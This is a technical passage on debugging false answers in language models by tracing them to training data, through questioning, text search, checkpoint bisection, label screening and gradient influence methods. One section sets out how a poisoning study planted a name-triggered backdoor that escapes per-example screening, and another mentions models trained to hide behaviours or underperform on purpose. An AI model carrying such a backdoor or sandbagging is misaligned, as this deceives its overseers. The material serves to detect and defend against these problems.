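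How firmly a model defends an answer also depends on what is already in the conversation. After Qwen3.5-27B had answered questions wrongly, Ni gave it short notes with the correct answers. The model corrected 80% of its wrong answers when the prompt left out its earlier attempt, but only 23% when the prompt included it. Including an earlier correct answer also made the model less likely to be misled by a wrong note. The effect was similar when Ni attributed the earlier solution to somebody else, so it doesn't seem to depend on the model recognising its own work. Ni tested only one model, but the result is a good reason to repeat important questions in a new conversation.

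A model that apologises when challenged may still keep its original claim. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies that 14 models gave when challenged. Five of the models had seven to nine billion parameters. The models apologised in 33% of replies, but 59% of the replies with an apology kept the original claim. The share of replies that abandoned the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The study did not assess whether the original claims were right, so a low rate could mean either that a model was usually right or that it defended its errors.

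Even a real correction usually lasts only for the conversation. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of harmful content rather than factual errors, four models accepted criticism of their output in all 6,377 cases tested. When the researchers submitted the original prompts in new sessions, both that day and a week later, the models again answered at least 99% of them instead of refusing. The earlier conversations had not changed the models' weights. *From Apology to Action* (2026) found that some model agents in a repeated game apologised for failing to cooperate and then failed to cooperate again.

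### Whether a model can report what it learned

Models can sometimes describe behaviours they were never trained to report, which is the best argument for questioning a model about its training. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this ability in 2025, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to the weights was enough to produce it. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to start its answers with arbitrary words. The model could then predict those words when asked about its own behaviour, though the test let it choose from only 50 words.

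Self-reports can also change when behaviour changes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models made harmful by fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, then described themselves more favourably after corrective training. The results were clearer for models trained on trivia than on code.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to make such reports. They started with a base model *M* and made many copies, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one small set of additional weights, *A*, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. The training minimised

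*L*(*A*) = −average of ln P(*yᵢ* | *x*; *M* + Δ*ᵢ* + *A*),

where Δ*ᵢ* is the change that gave copy *i* its behaviour, *x* is a general question about unusual behaviour, and *yᵢ* is a correct description. The copies' own weights stayed fixed. The hope was that the same adapter would also work on a new copy with an unknown behaviour.

With the adapter, models often reported their trained behaviours correctly. On behaviours held back from the adapter's training, the share of correct reports rose with model size, from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it was below 10% at every size. The researchers also tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to conceal a behaviour. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the adapter and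 53% with the next-best tool.

The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to make a model report one of the behaviours used in training even when the model has none of them. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so in 33.0% of responses, but comparable models that didn't underperform also reported it in 15.8%. The adapter was less effective for behaviours already present in the base model, producing correct reports 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when the same behaviours were introduced later. It could therefore be less useful for errors from pretraining.

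Reporting a behaviour is also different from recognising a falsehood. A model can report that it adds spelling errors without having learned why anyone would object, but it needs some information about the correct baking temperature to report that it learned a false one.

Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what it was. Some named the implanted claim. But they named it about as often when asked about recently learned *true* information, which suggests that the subject was merely prominent in the model. Mixing ordinary web text with the training documents and training the model to associate those documents with a special tag removed nearly all of this effect when models were asked only one question. A four-turn conversation with an investigating model still helped reveal the claim. Asking about "surprising beliefs" also helped,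 probably because the training documents used similar language. These questions can suggest subjects to investigate, but they can't establish which statements are false.

Other evidence suggests that self-reports are often generic. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own behaviour barely improved their descriptions of their general tendencies. Some apparent improvement occurred because training made the models' behaviour more typical, so a generic description fit them better.

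### A questioning protocol

Questioning works best when the debugger already suspects a particular claim and has a reliable source for the correct answer. They should first choose several true control claims that are about as obscure as the suspect one. Each test should start in a new conversation, with search off, and include several attempts.

1. **Paraphrase the question.** Ask it in different wordings, formats and languages. Slocum and colleagues' models learned false claims from English documents and repeated them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. An error that persists is unlikely to be a random guess or a response to one phrase, but a stable answer doesn't prove contamination, and an unstable one doesn't rule it out.

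2. **Set indirect tasks.** Ask for a plan, a calculation or some code that depends on the claim, without stating it. If the false version affects the result, the error extends beyond direct recall. If it doesn't, the task may not have required the claim, so check that changing the fact would change a correct answer.

3. **Ask for a critique.** Show the model a text containing the claim, attribute it to another model and ask whether anything is wrong. Include texts that contain only true claims, since the request may prompt the model to invent a fault. If it identifies the suspect claim and accepts the controls, it probably has some information that conflicts with the error. If it misses the claim, it may lack that information or fail to use it.

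4. **Hold a debate.** Use the same number of turns for the suspect claim and the controls. Point out contradictions first and supply the correct answer only in a separate run, because a model may simply copy it. Also run a version that asks the model to reconsider without giving an objection, since some answers will change anyway. Judge the final claim, not the tone of the reply, and then ask the original question in a new conversation.

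   | | Keeps the true controls | Gives up the true controls |
   |---|---|---|
   | **Keeps the suspect claim** | The model is generally firm, which says nothing about the claim's truth | The suspect claim is more resistant than the controls, but may still be true |
   | **Gives up the suspect claim** | The model may have conflicting information | The model yields to pressure, so its concession is uninformative |

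5. **Compare a clean model.** Give the same tests to a model without the suspect training data. The best choice is a copy of the same base model trained in the same way on the remaining data. An earlier checkpoint is easier to obtain, but any difference could come from other training in between. A model from another developer can help identify a falsehood, but differences in design and data make it a poor test of the cause.

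Suppose the suspect model gives the false answer in 18 of 20 attempts. If the clean model does so in 17, the suspect data probably isn't the main cause. If the clean model does so in only two, the gap is strong evidence that the difference in their training caused the error, provided that the result holds across training runs. The comparison still doesn't show which documents are responsible. A debugger should save the questions and both sets of answers because they will be needed to test any repair.

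## Searching and screening the training data

Once a comparison with a clean model has tied an error to the training data, a debugger can look for the responsible documents by searching the text, finding out when during training the answer changed, and screening labelled examples for mistakes. These methods take less computation than those in the next section, which need a separate gradient for each training example. They find only possible causes, and the debugger must retrain the model without the suspected data to show that it caused the error.

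### Searching the text

The natural search term is the false answer. If a model says that cakes bake at 450°F, a debugger would search for that figure near the word "cake" and also count the documents that give 350°F. Models tend to be more confident in claims that appear more often in their training data, so if 40 documents give the false figure and 4,000 give the correct one, the 40 probably don't explain a confident error. The debugger should then check whether later fine-tuning explains it.

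Searching trillions of words for an exact phrase is fast with the right index. To build the index, a program sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another. Each comparison during a search then halves the range left to check, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion tokens.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that uses such an index to search the full training data of the open OLMo models. The tool finds the longest passages in a model's response that also appear word for word in the data. It keeps the passages made up of the rarest tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at an average of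 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, so many results are only loosely related to the response. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document influenced the response.

The ranking step uses BM25, a formula that search engines have relied on for decades. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives it as

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *kK*), with *K* = 1 − *b* + *b* × (document length / average length).

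The sum covers every query word *t* that occurs in the document, and *f* is the number of times it occurs. IDF measures how rare the word is across the corpus. It equals ln[(*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)], where *n* of the *N* documents contain the word. In a corpus of a million documents, the IDF is 9.2 for a drug name found in 100 of them and 2.2 for a word found in 100,000, so a match on the drug name counts about four times as much. The constant *k* limits the effect of repetition. With *k* = 1.2 and a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count only about twice as much as one. The constant *b* controls how much the formula penalises long documents, which contain more words of every kind.

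BM25 doesn't use the model, yet its results partly agree with those of influence methods, which estimate how much each document affected an output. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 documents both ways for 100 prompts. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. About a third of BM25's top 100 were among the 1,000 most influential documents. Ranking by influence took an hour per prompt on 16 graphics processors, so Anders and colleagues suggest searching with BM25 first and applying the influence method only to the results. On some benchmarks, text search outperforms gradient methods (see "Tracing an answer to training examples with gradients").

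### When search fails

Word matching works poorly when the model's output and its source use different words. In *LMLineage* (2026), BM25 similarity fell below published thresholds for detecting copied text in 67 of 71 sentences that language models had paraphrased. In a larger test in *FormBench* (2026), GPT-4o reworded 1,500 search queries about patents. BM25's score fell by 77%, while the scores of six neural search systems, which compare texts by numerical representations of their meaning, fell by 43% to 52%. Neural systems are therefore a better choice for paraphrases. Code has a similar problem, because renaming a variable breaks up every matching passage that contains it. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), this made OLMoTrace ineffective for passages longer than 15 tokens.

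Search also can't distinguish a document that makes a false claim from one that corrects it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that evidence for a scientific claim and evidence against it shared almost the same proportion of words with the claim. A person or another model therefore has to classify the search results before counting them as contamination.

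A rule that no document states is harder still to find. The network that drops carries may have learned to do so from thousands of wrong sums with no mention of carrying. A debugger who has worked out the rule can write a program that extracts every sum from the data, calculates the faulty rule's answer to each, and counts the matches. This doesn't help if the data contains no faulty sums and the network learned the rule because it never saw a carry. In that case, the debugger should count the examples for which the faulty and correct rules give different answers.

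### Checkpoint bisection

If a developer saved checkpoints, the debugger can find out when the model learned the error. At each checkpoint, they measure

*m* = ln P(false answer) − ln P(true answer),

averaged over several wordings of the question. A positive *m* means that the model prefers the falsehood. They start with an early checkpoint where *m* is negative and a late one where it is positive, test one halfway between, and keep the half in which the sign changes. With 154 checkpoints, this takes at most eight tests.

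The debugger then searches only the data that the model saw between the two checkpoints where bisection ended. Most checkpoints of the open Pythia models are 1,000 steps apart, and each step processed about 2.1 million tokens. Bisection therefore narrows the search from 300 billion tokens to 2.1 billion, or 0.7% of the data. That is still too much to read, but BM25 is much more useful on a collection of this size because fewer irrelevant documents can rank above the relevant ones.

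Bisection works best when the answer changes abruptly and only once, and "Locating the error inside the network" discusses such flips. If the answer changes back and forth, bisection will find one change of sign, which may not be the important one. Earlier data may also have caused most of the rise in *m*, with the final interval only moving it from −0.1 to 0.1. When the question takes little compute to run, it is better to test every checkpoint and look for the interval with the largest rise in *m*. The debugger should also plot some true control claims, since a sudden change in all of them suggests a general disturbance in training.

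The method requires more than saved weights. The developer also needs the exact data, a record of which examples went into each step, and a note of every restart or skipped batch. Some open models come with all or most of this:

- Pythia's developers released the complete data order, which is the same for every model size, as *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) describes.
- *OLMo* (2024) introduced models with more than 500 checkpoints, along with tools for inspecting the data used at each step.
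- OLMo 3 has checkpoints from three separate stages of training, which *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists, so a debugger can first find out which stage introduced the error.

Coverage is patchier elsewhere. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint came after 10 billion tokens, according to *Learning to Read Out* (2026).

Even good records can contain mistakes. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the published data order. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) had to piece together the one-billion-parameter model's log from three runs, and the first 2,000 steps were missing. A debugger who trusts a wrong record will inspect the wrong documents. The debugger can guard against this by checking that the later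 checkpoint predicts text from the interval somewhat better than similar text from just after it.

Developers can narrow the interval further by repeating part of the training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) retrained small networks from the same random seeds, saved them only at chosen steps, and compared a digital fingerprint of the weights with the original run's to confirm that the repetition was exact. To restart from a checkpoint partway through, a developer needs the saved state of the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, as well as the weights.

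Bisection is of little use for fine-tuning that repeats the same examples, because every pass includes all the suspect examples. In pretraining, bisection is easiest if the developer has tracked specific answers from the start. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes testing checkpoints of a Polish model with 11 billion parameters on benchmarks throughout training. It reports that a drop in scores usually pointed to a problem in the data and was rarely reversible. But general benchmarks missed the medical falsehoods described earlier, so a developer should also track questions about the facts that matter most.

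### Finding wrong labels

When the training data consists of inputs with labels, a model can help find the wrong ones. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe and provide as free software. It has four steps:

1. Split the data into four parts. For each part, train a model on the other three and record the probability it gives to every class for each example.
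2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable. If the chosen class differs from the label, the label is suspect.
4. Count the examples for each combination of label and chosen class, and scale the counts up to cover the examples that reached no threshold. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

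Here is a small example with eight film reviews:

| Review | Label | P(positive) | P(negative) | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | 0.98 | 0.02 | Positive |
| B | Positive | 0.95 | 0.05 | Positive |
| C | Positive | 0.92 | 0.08 | Positive |
| D | Positive | 0.35 | 0.65 | **Negative** |
| E | Negative | 0.15 | 0.85 | Negative |
| F | Negative | 0.30 | 0.70 | Negative |
| G | Negative | 0.60 | 0.40 | None |
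| H | Negative | 0.95 | 0.05 | **Positive** |

The threshold for positive is 0.80, the average of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.35. The threshold for negative is 0.50. The method flags D and H. It doesn't flag G, even though the model rates a positive label as more likely, because G's probability of 0.60 is low compared with what the model usually gives positive reviews. Three of the four reviews labeled negative reached a threshold, and one of those three is suspect. Scaling that up to all four gives 1.33 wrong labels. Adding D brings the estimate to 2.33 wrong labels, or 29% of the data.

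The probabilities have to come from models that did not train on the example, since a model that has learned a wrong label will predict it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this on small photographs, about 39.4% of which had wrong labels from human annotators. The model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but from only 0.6% after 40 passes, because the model had learned nearly all the wrong labels too.

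Holding examples back doesn't help with systematic errors that all four parts share. If annotators gave a negative label to every review that mentions subtitles, a model trained on any three parts learns the mistake and predicts the same wrong labels in the fourth. If the mistake came from one annotator or source, splitting the data by annotator or source should help, because the other parts won't contain it.

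In Li and colleagues' experiments, confident learning detected random label errors better than systematic ones. When about 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset were wrong at random, it separated right labels from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. When a similar share was wrong but each affected class had a fixed wrong label, such as "automobile" for trucks, the AUROC fell to 0.919. On a dataset with 100 classes and 40% of the labels moved to a similar class, the AUROC was only 0.691, and 44% of the labels that the method flagged were in fact correct.

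Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method finds every error under certain conditions. One is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class, which isn't the case for the subtitles mistake. The proof also requires each label to be more common among examples of its own class than among those of any other. If annotators mixed up two classes more often than not, the method could flag the correct labels.

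Real errors can be much harder to find than artificial ones. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers checked 40,000 scanned document pages and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8%. Confident learning, tested with 11 models, estimated the share at between 2% and 6% and found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. The models had learned from the collection's training labels, which may contain the same mistakes.

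### Signals from the course of training

Networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones, so the loss on each example is most informative early in training. In Li and colleagues' tests on photographs, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.980 after two passes, but only 0.757 after 40. The final loss was even less useful for text, averaging 0.564, not far above chance, across nine combinations of task and language model, including a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues' own method, which uses gradients, scored 0.723. Saving a checkpoint after the first pass takes little effort and makes it possible to compute early losses later.

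Dataset cartography records the probability that the model gives to each example's label after every pass through the training data, then computes the average and standard deviation for each example. An example whose probability stays low throughout is likely to be an error, while one whose probability varies widely is more likely to be ambiguous. The method needs only one training run, but the model trains on the same examples it is used to check.

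Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, compared the two methods on three Russian text datasets. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which gives equal weight to every class and has a maximum of 1:

| Training set | No filtering | Confident learning | Dataset cartography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, 49,123 examples | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.926 |
| Acceptable grammar, 8,524 examples | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.644 |
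| Logical entailment, 2,337 examples | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.644 |

Filtering improved only one result, and its test set had only about 290 examples, so the gain amounts to a handful of answers. Still, confident learning had removed 35% of that training set, and removing the same number of examples at random lowered the score to 0.523. The grammar result shows how filtering can do harm, because most of the examples that both methods removed came from the rarer class, "unacceptable", which a model is more likely to get wrong even when the labels are correct. It is safer to check flagged examples by hand before deleting them, especially those from rare classes.

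### Screening preference data

Confident learning needs a fixed set of classes, so it doesn't suit free-form answers. Preference data is also hard to screen because people often disagree about which response is better. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that close to 50% of the labels are wrong in some public preference datasets, and notes that errors are more common for complex or ambiguous prompts.

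Checking a trained model's accuracy does not replace screening its labels, because accuracy may not reveal the damage that bad labels cause. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped preference labels and trained reward models, which score responses, on them. Swapping about 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for another halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. The models' accuracy did not follow the same pattern.

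Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the results by direct preference optimization, and had a separate reward model score its responses. Four of the methods show the main pattern (higher is better):

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
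|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o judges wrong | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse labels that GPT-4o judges wrong | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models judge wrong | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse labels that most of six reward models judge wrong | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best score on every dataset. Reversing their labels was usually worse than leaving them alone, perhaps because reversing a correct label adds an error, whereas removing a correct pair only loses one example. The study doesn't show how many of the removed labels were wrong. The reward model that scored the responses may also share some preferences with the six that voted, which would favour their choices.

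### When no single example looks harmful

All these screening methods judge examples one at a time, or a suspect batch by itself, but an example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found poisoned examples that taught a model little or nothing on their own but produced a reliable backdoor when combined with clean ones.

In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael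 and never when it didn't. Longer training did not explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 Michael lists produced no German. Neither searching for German text nor checking the lists individually would have revealed the problem.

The effect also occurred with other kinds of data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on outdated bird names given to Michael. It answered like a 19th-century speaker in 8.1% of its responses to prompts with that name, and in 71.9% when the data also included modern bird names given to other people. They also trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the wrong label "7". It then misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of other digits lowered it to 6.2%. To strengthen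 the effect, the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data but lack the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so either could explain the German. The regression penalises large coefficients, which favours the task because it is a much more prominent feature than the name. The model therefore links German to lists of numbers and behaves normally in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without German, so the name becomes the best explanation, and the name can appear in any conversation.

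This is only a hypothesis about how the language models learn, and it does not explain why enough poisoned lists produced the backdoor in a Gemma model without clean data. The language-model experiments covered only two small models fine-tuned on constructed data, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs by accident.

Training a model on a suspect batch alone could make the batch look harmless. A safer test is to retrain on the full mixture with and without the batch. Even then, an improvement doesn't prove that the removed examples were false or badly labelled, because removing the clean lists would also have prevented the German answers.

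## Tracing an answer to training examples with gradients

Text search finds documents that resemble an answer, whether or not they influenced it. Gradient methods estimate how the answer would differ if the model had trained without a particular example. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once for each example, or a million times for a million examples, so gradient methods work from the finished model or a record of its training instead. Their estimates range from nearly exact to no better than chance.

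### The influence function

The basic formula comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a single data point can change an estimate. Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on example *z* of a model with weights θ. Suppose that training on *n* examples finds the weights θ* with the lowest average loss. Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

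(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*zᵢ*, θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ).

At the new minimum, the gradient is zero:

(1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(*zᵢ*, θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0.

The best weights θ depend on ε. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

*H* (dθ/dε) + ∇*L*(*z*, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ*),

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. In the original average, *z* has a weight of 1/*n*, so deleting it corresponds to ε = −1/*n*. For any quantity *m* that we can measure on the model, the predicted effect of deleting *z* is therefore

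change in *m* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*m*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ*).

Each term has a simple meaning:

- ∇*L*(*z*, θ*) is the gradient of the training example. Training on *z* pushes the weights against this gradient, so deleting *z* lets them move back along it.
- *H*⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the data. Where other examples hold the weights firmly, the loss curves steeply and the weights move little. Where few other examples constrain them, they move further.
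- ∇*m* converts the movement of the weights into a change in the answer.

To debug a false answer, we can set *m* = ln P(false answer) − ln P(true answer), the same measure as in checkpoint bisection. A large negative prediction then marks an example whose deletion should weaken the false answer. Papers use different sign conventions, and the wrong sign would put the documents that taught the model the truth at the top of the list, so we should check the sign on a known case before sorting the results.

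### A mean with one wrong label

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts that number for everything. Its training data is 1, 1, 1 and 9, where the 9 is a mislabelled 1, and its loss on an example *x* is ½(*x* − θ)². The best fit is the mean, 3. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so *H* = 1. If *m* is θ itself, the predicted change is a quarter of the example's gradient, θ* − *x*:

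| Deleted example | Gradient | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 9 | −6 | −1.5 | −2 |
| One of the 1s | 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 |

The formula identifies the wrong label but understates the effect of deleting it, because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Deleting the 9 also removes a quarter of that curvature, which limits how far the fit moves. With 10,000 examples instead of four, this error would be only 0.01%.

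The error can be large even in a big dataset if an example is unusual. In linear regression, the true change is the predicted change divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the example's leverage, which measures how much the fit at that point depends on the example itself. Here *h* is 1/4. An example that is the only one of its kind can have a leverage close to 1, and the formula then greatly understates its effect. If something similar happens in language models, the estimates will be poor for obscure facts that only one or two documents mention.

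Deleting a group of examples makes the approximation worse. Adding a second 9 to the data raises the mean to 4.2. The formula predicts that deleting either 9 lowers the mean by 0.96, so deleting both should lower it by 1.92, but it actually lowers it by 3.2.

### What neural networks break

The derivation relies on several assumptions that hold for a mean but not for most neural networks:

- The loss has a single lowest point and rises in every direction from it. A network's loss can be flat in some directions, so that *H* has no inverse, or curve downwards in others.
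- Training has reached that lowest point. Developers usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling.
- Deleting the data changes the model only slightly, so a straight-line estimate is good enough.
- The effects of different examples add up. If 50 documents repeat a falsehood, deleting one may do almost nothing, while deleting all 50 removes the error.
- The same data always produces the same model. In practice, the random starting weights and the order of the data also matter.

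The usual remedy for the first two problems is to replace *H* with *G* + λ*I*. *G* is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature when the loss is cross-entropy. The damping term λ*I* adds a small positive curvature in every direction, so the sum has an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains both changes.

These changes also alter what the formula estimates, as *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes the new quantity as the effect of starting from the trained network and changing the loss on one example, while penalizing changes to the weights and to the network's other outputs. This is closer to making a finished model unlearn an example than to training a new model without it. The estimate can still help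 a debugger find suspicious documents, but it doesn't show that leaving them out of training would have prevented the error.

### How the approximations differ

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. The main methods differ in how they avoid computing it and in how much of the training run they take into account:

| Method | How it scores a training example | What it needs |
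|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Compares the example's gradient with the query's and ignores curvature | Final weights |
| TracIn | Adds up the same comparison over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate | Checkpoints |
| TRAK | Compresses the gradients at random and estimates curvature from the compressed versions | Final weights, sometimes of several models |
| TrackStar | Compresses the gradients, reduces the directions that are usually large, and scales every gradient to the same length | Final weights |
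| EK-FAC | Estimates the curvature of each layer from two much smaller matrices | Final weights |
| SOURCE | Divides training into segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each | Checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Differentiates the answer through every training step | The whole training run |

Gradient similarity and TracIn are both based on the effect of a single training step. If a model takes one step on example *z* with learning rate η, its loss on a query *q* changes by about −η∇*L*(*q*) · ∇*L*(*z*). If the two gradients point the same way, training on *z* makes the queried answer more likely. TracIn adds up these effects over the training run but ignores how later steps strengthen or undo earlier ones.

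TRAK and TrackStar save memory by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks the gradients while roughly preserving comparisons between them. In one experiment discussed below, this reduced a gradient from 129.9 million numbers to 4,000. EK-FAC instead saves memory by approximating the Hessian, which describes the curvature. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. EK-FAC approximates that part using two matrices of a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, and then corrects the approximation's curvature in each direction.

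SOURCE shows how TracIn and the influence function are related. In a direction with curvature μ, it multiplies the example's gradient by

[1 − (1 − ημ)^Δ] / μ,

where Δ is the number of training steps in the segment. With η = 0.1 and Δ = 100, a direction with a curvature of 1 gets a factor of almost exactly 1/μ = 1, as in the influence function. A direction with a curvature of 0.001 gets 9.95, which is close to TracIn's ηΔ = 10. The influence function would give it 1,000, because it assumes that training has continued long enough for the weights to settle even in this nearly flat direction. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced SOURCE, the method is especially useful when training stopped early or had several stages. Most language models fit both descriptions.

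### Following the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations. It fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the weight given to each example can change the final model. It then works backwards from the final model through the training steps. At each step, it reloads the saved state and the batch, and calculates how much each example in the batch contributed to the answer through that step.

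The standard test of such methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and compare the actual changes in the model's loss with the predicted ones. The score is the rank correlation between the two, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, while the better of TRAK and EK-FAC scored 0.25. On a two-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the other two did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, as in the example with two 9s.

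Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One backward run can measure any weighted sum of queries, so a debugger can trace the average of *m* over 20 wordings of a question with the same computation as for one wording. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to reduce the computation needed for large sets of queries.

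MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning a small change to the data has a similarly small and regular effect on the model. Some standard training procedures have to be modified to meet this condition.

Long training runs are a more serious obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For an 86-million-parameter model, the calculation over all 30,518 steps produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, and 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the size of these numbers gave usable scores, but in two runs they correlated with retraining at only 0.17 and 0.22, which could easily be chance with 12 subsets per test. In a 152-million-parameter model, the typical correlation over 100-step windows was at least 0.86 at all four points in training they tested. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave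 almost no correlation on the same subsets.

Short windows suit someone who has already used bisection to find when the error appeared. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which may be too long a window. For the 86-million-parameter model, the correlation fell to −0.08 over a window of 400 steps, although the smaller batches used in that test may have contributed.

Even accurate scores apply only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlation between the old and new rankings of the same blocks of text was between −0.01 and 0.09. If a developer deletes the top-ranked blocks and retrains from a new seed, those blocks may no longer matter.

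Patterns for whole categories of data did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts, such as "88 * 2 = 176", took up more than twice their share of the most helpful blocks in every run. They were just as overrepresented among the most harmful blocks, so a category's share of the top scores doesn't show whether it helps overall. To find out, Lee and colleagues deleted each category in turn. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Totaling the scores by source or document type and then testing the suspect group is therefore safer than relying on a single document's rank.

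The formula also has to match the optimizer. Many trajectory methods assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and carries momentum from earlier steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derived a formula for AdamW and compared the estimates from both versions with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one training step. At the lowest learning rate tested, the AdamW version raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. At the highest learning rate, its correlation for Llama was only 0.28. Larger steps make the straight-line estimate less accurate, and the errors build up over the steps that follow.

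### Why confidence hides its own cause

Gradient methods are weak at tracing errors the model has learned well, because training on a token it already predicts confidently produces almost no gradient, even if that token is the false answer.

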